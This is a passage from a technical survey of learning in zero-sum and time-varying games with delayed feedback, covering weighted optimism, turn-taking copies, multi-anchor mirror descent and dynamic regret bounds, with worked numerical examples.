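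They compare play with an idealised rule that uses rewards from the future. Let k be the weight beyond m, so that k is 1 or 6 for a delay of ten. The idealised rule is

z_{t+1} = z_t + iη·(z_t + k·(z_{t+1} − z_t)).

No player can follow it directly, because the new position appears on both sides. The bracket estimates where the players will be k rounds from now. Solving for z_{t+1} shows that each round multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by

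(1 + (k − 1)²·η²)/(1 + k²·η²).

With η = 0.01, this is 0.9999 for k = 1 and 0.9989 for k = 6. Over 10,000 rounds, the distance falls from 1 to 0.61 for k = 1 and to 0.004 for k = 6. A direct calculation for real players with a delay of ten gives almost the same distances, 0.64 with a weight of 11 and 0.004 with a weight of 16.

The larger weight also allows larger steps. With a delay of ten, players in the one-number game converge for step sizes up to about 0.031 when the weight is 11 and up to about 0.050 when it is 16.

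The theorems cover games with payment x·A·y, unconstrained strategies and an invertible matrix A. They are the first to give a rate of convergence for this method under delays. The distance from equilibrium after t rounds is at most of order

- exp(−c·t/m⁵) with a weight of m + 1, and
- exp(−c·t/(m²·log m)) with a weight of 3m/2 + 1,

where c is a constant that depends on the game. If the delay doubles from ten to twenty rounds, the time that the bound allows for convergence grows about 25-fold in the first case and only about fourfold in the second.

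The true rates are probably faster than these. Extending the small-step calculation for the one-number game suggests that, with the best step size, the distance shrinks at a rate of order 1/m³ per round for a weight of m + 1 and 1/m for a weight of 3m/2 + 1. The constant c also falls with the sixth power of κ, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which A stretches a vector, so the bound for a game with κ = 10 would be a million times slower than for one with κ = 1. The advantage of extra prediction is more reliable than the exact rates, and it also appeared in experiments with Matching Pennies and with random games with five actions per player.

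### Taking turns between copies

Zhuang, Tsuchiya and Ito (2026), in *Optimal Learning in Games under Delayed Feedback*, avoid the delay by having each player run m + 1 independent copies of the standard optimistic algorithm, which take turns. With a delay of one round (m = 1), one copy plays the odd rounds and the other plays the even ones. The feedback from round 1 arrives in time for round 3, and likewise each copy always has the feedback from its previous round before it plays again.

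If both players do this, each copy of the x-player always meets the corresponding copy of the y-player, so the repeated game splits into m + 1 separate games without delays. A player's overall regret is at most the sum of its copies' regrets, because each copy is compared with the best fixed strategy for its own rounds, which does at least as well in those rounds as any single strategy fixed for the whole game. In the two-action example, each pair of copies has a total regret of at most 3, so the bound is 3·(m + 1). For a delay of ten rounds, that is 33 instead of 198.

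Zhuang and colleagues prove that each player's regret is of order m + 1, up to logarithmic factors, and that no method can improve on this order in all games. A simple game shows why a lower limit of this kind must exist:

| | y-player: heads | y-player: tails |
|---|---|---|
| x-player: heads | 1 | 0 |
| x-player: tails | 0 | −1 |

Whatever the opponent plays, heads costs the x-player 1 more than tails and earns the y-player 1 more. The players choose their first m + 1 strategies before receiving any feedback, so these strategies cannot depend on the matrix. We can relabel the actions so that each player puts at least half of its total probability in those rounds on its worse action, and so loses at least (m + 1)/2 compared with its better action. Neither player can recover this loss later, because its worse action never does better than the other.

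However, running copies requires both players to know the delay and follow the same schedule. If the delay is one round but the y-player uses three copies, the x-player's odd-round copy faces the first, third and second of them in turn. Those three may be playing different strategies, so the x-player's rewards can jump between rounds even if each copy's strategy changes slowly. Each copy also starts from scratch and learns from only a fraction of the rounds, which is one in eleven when the delay is ten.

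### Delays that vary and are not known in advance

A schedule based on the longest delay suits irregular delays poorly. Suppose that one reward vector out of 10,000 arrives 1,000 rounds late and all the others arrive on time. Players who plan for the worst case would need 1,001 copies, although at most one round's feedback is missing at any time.

Esposito and colleagues therefore measure delay by σ_max, the largest number of earlier rounds whose feedback is still missing at any one time. σ_max equals m when the delay is a constant m, and it equals 1 in the example. The total delay in the example is 1,000, so the single-learner benchmark rises only from 100 to √11,000 ≈ 105.

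Copies can adapt to unknown delays. Joulani and colleagues' 2013 method, BOLD, gives each round to any copy that is not waiting for feedback and creates a new copy if all of them are waiting. The choice of free copy affects the regret bound. Suppose all the feedback from one block of 100 rounds arrives at the end of the block, and feedback in the other 9,900 rounds arrives immediately. The block forces the player to create 100 copies. If a copy's regret over k rounds is √k and the copies share the rounds equally, the bound on total regret is 100 × √100 = 1,000. If the player always chooses the oldest free copy, one copy plays 9,901 rounds and the other 99 play once each, so the bound is about 199. The benchmark for these delays is √14,950 ≈ 122.

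Esposito and colleagues prove that, against any opponent, always choosing the oldest free copy keeps regret within a factor of about √(1 + log(σ_max + 1)) of the benchmark. With 100 copies, this factor is about 2.4. They also prove that for some delay sequences, no way of assigning rounds to copies can remove the factor.

### Staying close to several past strategies

To remove the extra factor, Esposito and colleagues use a single learner and change how it updates its strategy. An optimistic update penalises the distance between the new strategy and the last one, which offsets the prediction errors when each prediction is one round old. With a delay, a reward vector may describe a strategy from many rounds ago. The error then depends on how far the players have moved since that round, so penalising the distance from the latest strategy alone does not offset it.

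Their method, multi-anchor optimistic online mirror descent, penalises the distance from several past strategies, which they call anchors. Let g_s be the loss vector of round s, which is the reward vector with its sign reversed, and h_s the prediction that the player used in its place. After round t, the player chooses the strategy w that minimises

w·(h_{t+1} + Σ (g_s − h_s)) + Σ c_s·D(w, w_s).

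The first sum covers the rounds whose feedback has just arrived. It replaces each old prediction with the true vector, and h_{t+1} adds a prediction for the next round. The second sum covers the anchors w_s, with weights c_s and distance measure D.

If D is half the squared distance and the strategies are unconstrained, the result is the weighted average of the anchors, minus the vector in brackets divided by the total weight. Suppose a player's strategy is a single number, now 0.6, and feedback arrives from a round when it was 0.2, with the bracket equal to 0.4. An ordinary update with a weight of 4 on the current strategy moves the player to 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5. With a weight of 3 on the current strategy and 1 on the old one, the average of the anchors is 0.5 and the player moves to 0.4. The loss vector accurately described the game at 0.2, so the second update keeps the player closer to that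 point when it uses the vector.

The weights have to satisfy two conditions that pull in opposite directions:

1. An old strategy needs a large weight when its feedback arrives, to cover the prediction error.
2. The total weight that a strategy ever receives as an anchor must not exceed the weight that the player used to compute it. Otherwise the distances to the comparison strategy, which cancel from round to round in the usual proof, pile up instead.

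The solution is to hold back a share of each strategy's weight until its feedback arrives. The share depends on the largest number of rounds, counting the current one, that have been waiting for feedback at once since the strategy was played. With a constant delay of ten, this number never exceeds 11, so each waiting strategy keeps at least an eleventh of the adjustable weight. When prediction errors are larger than expected, the player adds new weight through a fixed starting point. The player doesn't need to know the delays in advance, but must know how large the payoff gradients can be and how quickly they change.

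The player predicts with the oldest loss vector that it has received but not yet used as a prediction. Using each vector only once limits how much extra weight any one anchor receives. If late feedback leaves no unused vector, the player predicts zero, which happens in at most σ_max + 1 rounds.

### What the method guarantees

If both players use the method, each one's regret is of order σ_max + 1, and the duality gap of their average strategies is of order (σ_max + 1)/T. This matches the lower bound that Zhuang and colleagues proved for constant delays. Against an arbitrary opponent, a player's regret is of order √(T + d_tot), which matches the benchmark for a single learner. The player does not need to know how its opponent learns to get either guarantee.

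The table gives bounds on the two players' total regret under constant delays in the two-action example, using the constants from each proof. The last row comes from the game in which heads is always worse for one player and better for the other.

| Method | Delay of 1 | Delay of 10 | Delay of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism with weight m + 1 | 9 | 198 | 15,453 |
| m + 1 copies taking turns | 6 | 33 | 303 |
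| Several anchors | 55 | 300 | 2,759 |
| Lower limit for any method | 2 | 11 | 101 |

When the delay is known and constant, the copies have the best bound at every delay length. The anchors' bound also grows in proportion to the delay, but its constant is about nine times as large. It becomes better than the bound for weighted optimism somewhere between delays of 10 and 100. The main advantage of the anchors is that they still work when delays are unknown, when they vary, or when the opponent does not cooperate.

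Unlike the results for weighted optimism, these guarantees concern regret and average strategies, not the convergence of the strategies themselves.

The method extends to more than two players in games where total regret cannot be negative, such as networks of zero-sum games. In these games, each of the N players has regret of order N·(σ_max + 1).

The fast rates assume that both players receive the feedback from a given round at the same time. The x-player's prediction error depends on how far the y-player has moved since the round that the prediction came from, and the y-player's penalty covers its movement since the round that its own prediction came from. The two cancel only if these are the same round. If the delays differ, the players can tell each other which rounds they have feedback for and treat a round's feedback as missing until both have it. Each player's regret is then of the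 order of the sum of the two players' largest numbers of rounds awaiting feedback. The players need a reasonably prompt channel for these messages, which may be hard to arrange between competitors.

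## When payoffs change and feedback is late

A firm may see its sales figures weeks late while demand shifts from month to month. Its feedback is then out of date because both its competitors' output and the market have changed. Taking smaller learning steps or giving more weight to predictions can reduce the effect of competitors' changes, but not, in general, the effect of market changes. In some games the two effects partly cancel.

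### The gap over several rounds

If feedback arrives m rounds late, the feedback gap is the sum of m+1 one-round changes. Each change has two parts, one caused by the changing payoff matrix and the other by the opponent's learning.

The opponent parts usually add up, because a slow learner keeps moving in much the same direction for many rounds. Each is of order η, so a smaller step size shrinks their sum. The payoff parts may add up or cancel. They cancel in the sign-flipping game when the delay is one round, because two flips restore the original matrix, so the latest feedback comes from the same matrix that the next round uses.

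The opponent's movement and the change in payoffs can add up during a delay. Suppose that in the one-number form of Matching Pennies the x-player's loss is x·(y − c_t), so its reward is c_t − y, and c_t rises by 0.01 per round. With η = 0.01 and a delay of ten rounds, a y-player facing an x-player at distance 1 from zero moves by about 0.11 before the feedback arrives. The rise in c_t changes the x-player's reward by another 0.11. Halving the step size halves the y-player's movement but doesn't affect the rise in c_t. Even if both players stopped moving, the change due to c_t would remain.

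The payoff part can shrink when the equilibrium does not move. In the sign-flipping game, this part approaches zero as the players approach uniform play, but the rewards shrink just as fast, so prompt feedback remains just as misleading.

### Guessing the missing rewards

*Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (Flaspohler, Orabona and colleagues, 2021) treats delay as a special case of optimistic learning. A learner with a delay of m rounds behaves like a learner without delay whose prediction cancels out the last m feedback vectors. The delayed learner should therefore predict the sum of the m missing vectors and the next one, rather than the next one alone.

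Their regret bound holds for any sequence of losses, so it also covers changing payoffs. The amount each round adds to the bound grows with the square of the error in the predicted sum when that error is small, but only in proportion to the error when it is large. With a suitable step size, regret is therefore of order √((m+1)·T) even when the predictions are bad. They tested their methods on forecasts of temperature and rainfall two to six weeks ahead. A year may provide only 26 such forecasts, and several go out before the first result arrives.

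In a fixed game with players who change their strategies slowly, a weight of m+1 on the latest vector seen is a good guess. In the sign-flipping game, the unseen vectors alternate in sign. The right weight is about 0 if m is odd, because the unseen vectors nearly cancel, and about −1 if m is even, because their sum is close to the negative of the latest vector seen. A player must therefore know how the payoffs change, as well as how long the delay is, to choose the weight.

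Random changes harm the player less. If the missing vectors are independent with mean zero, a hundred of them add up to a vector about ten times as long as a typical one, rather than a hundred times, so a player that predicts zero loses much less than you would expect from the length of the delay.

### Weighted optimism when the matrix varies

The RVU inequality for weighted optimism holds for any sequence of reward vectors, so it still holds when payoffs change. The proof by Fujimoto and colleagues uses the strong convexity of the regularizer and replaces each missing vector with the latest one, but it uses no property of the game. They use the fixed matrix only afterwards, to bound changes in the rewards in terms of the players' movement.

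With a weight of m+1, the squared one-round changes in the rewards enter the bound with a factor of λ²·η, where λ = (m+1)(m+2)/2. Each squared change is at most 4·Δ_t² plus eight times the opponent's squared movement, as in the earlier two-action example. For η up to about 0.177/λ, the movement terms cover the opponents' part. Apart from a small term for the first round, the two players' total regret is then at most

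1/(2η) + 8λ²·η·V_T.

This bound is calculated from their theorem and is not itself a published result. If V_T is at least 2, the best step size is 1/(4λ√V_T), and the bound becomes 4λ√V_T. A delay of ten rounds therefore multiplies the undelayed bound by λ = 66.

For long delays, such a bound is rarely useful. With a delay of ten and 10,000 rounds, the single-learner benchmark is 332, ignoring constants. The new bound is smaller only if 66√V_T is below 332, which requires V_T below about 25, and six complete sign flips already bring V_T to 24.

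Each of the copies that Zhuang and colleagues use plays every (m+1)th round, so the regret bound depends on how much the matrix changes over m+1 rounds. Let V′ be the sum of the squares of these changes. The same calculation gives a total regret of at most about 4√((m+1)·V′) when V′ is large enough for the step size behind this bound to be the best choice. If the payoffs drift steadily in one direction, V′ is close to (m+1)²·V_T, and for a delay of ten the bound is 146√V_T instead of 264√V_T.

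V′ can also be far smaller than V_T. In the sign-flipping game with a delay of one round, each copy faces a fixed matrix, so V′ is zero. Total regret stays below 6 forever, while the corresponding bound for optimism without a delay is about 800 after 10,000 rounds. The players need to know that the delay is one round, but not that the payoffs flip.

The multi-anchor method of Esposito and colleagues gives a bound of the same order in m and V′. Their main inequality holds however the reward vectors are generated, and the method does not require V′ in advance.

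A limit on total regret does not ensure play near equilibrium. With or without a delay, players in the sign-flipping game can have zero regret while playing as far from equilibrium as possible. The copies are an exception in this game because their regret is measured separately on odd and even rounds, so each copy's average strategies approach the equilibrium of its own matrix.

A result about equilibrium would generally require comparing players with strategies that change with the game. Zhang and colleagues do this in their dynamic version of RVU, which they prove for prompt feedback. Fujimoto and colleagues and Esposito and colleagues compare players only with fixed strategies.

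### How a delay can help

The harm from delayed feedback does not always add to the harm from changing payoffs. In the one-number sign-flipping game, plain gradient play spirals outwards when feedback is prompt but inwards when it arrives one round late. This result comes from a short calculation, not a published theorem.

With z and a_t as before, the delayed update is

z_{t+1} = z_t + iη·a_{t−1}·z_{t−1}.

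Suppose the players start at (1, 0) with η = 0.1. They have no feedback in time for round 2, so they do not move. In rounds 3 to 6 they play (1, 0.1), (1, 0), (0.99, 0.1) and (0.99, 0). By round 8 they are at (0.98, 0).

In general, two rounds turn the pair (z_t, z_{t−1}) into (z_{t+2}, z_{t+1}) through a two-by-two matrix whose diagonal entries add up to 1 and whose determinant is η². The factor ρ by which play grows or shrinks every two rounds therefore satisfies

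ρ² − ρ + η² = 0.

The larger solution is about 1 − η². In a fixed game, the same delay makes the distance grow by a factor of about 1 + 3η² every two rounds. After 1,000 rounds with η = 0.1, players who started at distance 1 are at these distances:

| Plain gradient play | Fixed game | Sign-flipping game |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | 145 | 145 |
| One-round delay | 1.4 million | 0.006 |

This happens because two successive pushes in the sign-flipping game have opposite signs and almost cancel. A small remainder is left because the players move between the two reward measurements. With prompt feedback, this remainder points outwards. With a one-round delay, the players made that move under payoffs of the opposite sign, so the remainder points inwards. In a fixed game, successive pushes have the same sign, and both are out of date in the same direction.

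Longer delays follow the same pattern. For small steps and a prediction weight of n, the factor every two rounds is about

- 1 + (2m − 2n + 1)·η² in the fixed game, and
- 1 + (−1)^m·(2n + 1)·η² in the sign-flipping game.

The table shows the change in distance every two rounds, in units of η². Positive numbers mean that the players move away from equilibrium.

| Delay m | Fixed, plain rule | Fixed, weight m+1 | Sign-flipping, plain rule | Sign-flipping, weight m+1 |
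|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +3 |
| 1 | +3 | −1 | −1 | −5 |
| 2 | +5 | −1 | +1 | +7 |
| 3 | +7 | −1 | −1 | −9 |

A weight of m+1 makes play converge in the fixed game at every delay m. In the sign-flipping game, it makes play converge or diverge faster, whichever it does under the plain rule, so convergence still depends on whether the delay is odd or even. With a delay of ten, a weight of 11 and η = 0.01, the distance in the sign-flipping game grows by a factor of tens of thousands over 10,000 rounds.

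For the plain rule, the calculation extends to any sequence of payoffs a_t in the one-number game. Let R(j) be the average of a_t·a_{t−j}, which measures how similar the payoffs are to those j rounds earlier. For small steps, the distance from equilibrium changes each round by a factor of about

1 + η²·(R(0)/2 + R(1) + … + R(m)).

In a fixed game with a_t = 1, every R(j) is 1 and each extra round of delay makes the result worse. If a coin flip decides the sign of the payoffs in each round, all the terms after the first are close to zero, so a delay makes almost no difference. If the sign flips every ten rounds, a delay can be harmful or helpful, depending on its length. With η = 0.01, players who start at distance 1 are, after 10,000 rounds, at distance 1.65 with prompt feedback, about 12 with a delay of five rounds, and about 0.08 with a delay of 15.

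A player with prompt feedback could create such a delay by waiting the right number of rounds before using each reward vector. But both players would have to do this, and they would need to know when the payoffs will change. The wrong delay makes things worse, as the five-round delay did.

### Dynamic regret for a single learner

The strongest general results on changing payoffs and late feedback concern a single learner, compared with a strategy that moves a total distance C over T rounds. When feedback arrives without delay, the lowest achievable dynamic regret is of order √(T·(1 + C)).

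Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, extend this to arbitrary delays. Their method adapts the one by Zhang, Lu and Zhou. Each copy of gradient descent applies reward vectors as they arrive, and a delayed form of multiplicative weights sets the weights of the copies. Its dynamic regret is of order

√((T + d_tot)·(1 + C)),

where d_tot is the sum of all the delays. For 10,000 rounds, a delay of ten and C = 99, this is about 3,300, compared with 1,000 without a delay. In the worst case the two effects therefore multiply, since the delay raises the bound by a factor of √11 however much the comparison strategy moves. Wan and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same form that uses the longest delay instead of the average. The two match when every delay is the same.

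The main difficulty in the proof is "comparator drift", which arises because the learner uses feedback in order of arrival, and this may differ from the order of play. The 500th feedback vector to arrive might describe round 501, which has a different comparison strategy from round 500. The problem disappears if feedback arrives in order, as it does with a constant delay.

Suppose that the feedback from round 1 arrives 1,000 rounds late, all other feedback is prompt, and the comparison strategy switches once, at round 500, from one action to the other, a distance of √2. Then only two vectors are matched with the wrong strategy, and the drift is 2√2 ≈ 2.8. Multiplying the longest delay by the distance moved gives a simple bound of about 1,400. The 2024 conference version of the paper used this bound unless feedback arrived in order. The extended version replaces it with a bound of order √((T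 + d_tot)·C), which is about 125 here.

If the learner sees only the loss of the strategy it played, its regret over T rounds is of order (√k·T^(3/4) + √(T + d_tot))·√(1 + C), where k is the number of coordinates in its strategy and d_tot is the total delay. Average delays of up to about k·√T rounds do not change this order, because the √k·T^(3/4) term, which comes from seeing only one loss value per round, is already at least as large as the delay term. When T is 10,000, this limit is about 100 rounds per coordinate.

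*Parameter-free Dynamic Regret* (Qiu, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same dependence on the delays by treating delay as a penalty on movement. In each round, the penalty is the distance the learner moves multiplied by the number of reward vectors still missing. The learner adds up the vectors that arrive and moves only when the length of their sum exceeds the current penalty per unit of distance, so it waits for stronger evidence when more feedback is missing. Unlike Wan and colleagues' method, this one allows strategies of any size. Its regret bound grows with the size of the comparison strategy, which the learner need not know in advance.

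This caution can keep a learner from adapting when a game's payoffs alternate. Suppose the learner receives reward vectors of (−0.4, 0.4) and (0.4, −0.4) in turn, with a delay of one round. If reward vectors can be as long as √2, the saved total must be longer than 1.41 before the learner moves. It is never longer than 0.57, so the learner never moves. The learner matches every fixed strategy on average but gives up the 0.4 per round that it could win by switching actions every round.

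### From single learners to games

Each player in a time-varying game can treat its opponent as part of a changing environment, so these bounds apply to both players. They also imply a result about the value of the games when both players use the method of Wan and colleagues and each is compared with its equilibrium strategy in every round.

1. Against any opponent, the x-player's equilibrium strategy would have cost it at most the value v_t in round t.
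2. Its actual total loss is therefore at most Σ v_t plus its dynamic regret.
3. In the same way, the y-player's total winnings are at least Σ v_t minus its own dynamic regret.

Dynamic Nash-equilibrium regret, the gap between the total payoff and the sum of the game values, is therefore at most of order √((T + d_tot)·(1 + P_T)), where T is the number of rounds, d_tot is the total delay and P_T is the equilibrium path length. If the equilibrium never moves, the bound after 10,000 rounds with a delay of ten is of order 332, or 0.03 per round. This is a weak guarantee, because the regret can be zero even when play is far from equilibrium.

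A few papers prove results specifically for games with both changing payoffs and late feedback. One is *Decentralized Nash Equilibria Learning for Online Game with Bandit Feedback* (Meng, Li and Chen, 2022), where each player sees only the late values of its own cost and of its contribution to a shared limit. Players estimate gradients from these values and exchange information with their neighbours. The game must be strongly monotone in every round. With a delay of m rounds, the expected regret grows more slowly than T if (m+1)·log T and (m+1)·P_T do. The delay may grow with T, but if it grows like √T, for example, P_T must grow more slowly than √T.

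Their regret measure replaces the other players' actual strategies with their equilibrium strategies. If the players share no constraints, strong monotonicity with constant μ makes each player's regret at least μ/2 times the sum of its squared distances from equilibrium. Low regret therefore means that players track the moving equilibrium. In the modified Matching Pennies game, where μ is 1/2, the x-player's regret is exactly x²/4 per round. In ordinary Matching Pennies the measure is useless, because every strategy has zero regret against an opponent who plays uniformly.

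Two later papers allow the delays to vary. *Distributed online generalized Nash Equilibrium learning in multi-cluster games* (2024) studies competing groups of players. Each player keeps a record of which rounds its feedback came from and combines the gradients that arrive together. Under some conditions, regret and the violation of shared constraints both grow more slowly than the number of rounds, T.

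Odeyomi, Ogunfunmi and Laba (2025), in *Differentially Private Online Distributed Aggregative Games*, let delays differ between players as well as over time. In their games, a player's cost depends on its own action and an average over all players, as when households compete for electricity. Messages between neighbours may also be late, and players add random noise to them for privacy. Assuming that delays stay below a fixed limit and every game is strongly monotone, they prove that regret, again measured against opponents at equilibrium, grows more slowly than T. In their simulation, the running average of each player's actions converges, which is weaker than convergence of the actions themselves.

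All three papers rely on communication between players, and at least two of them require strong monotonicity, which Matching Pennies lacks. For zero-sum matrix games, no published theorem seems to cover changing payoffs together with delayed feedback, apart from the guarantees each player has as a single learner. In particular, none gives conditions for the strategies themselves to converge. The sign-flipping game suggests that such conditions could not depend only on the length of the delay and the size of the payoff changes, since the strategies in that game converge with a delay of one round but not with a delay of two.
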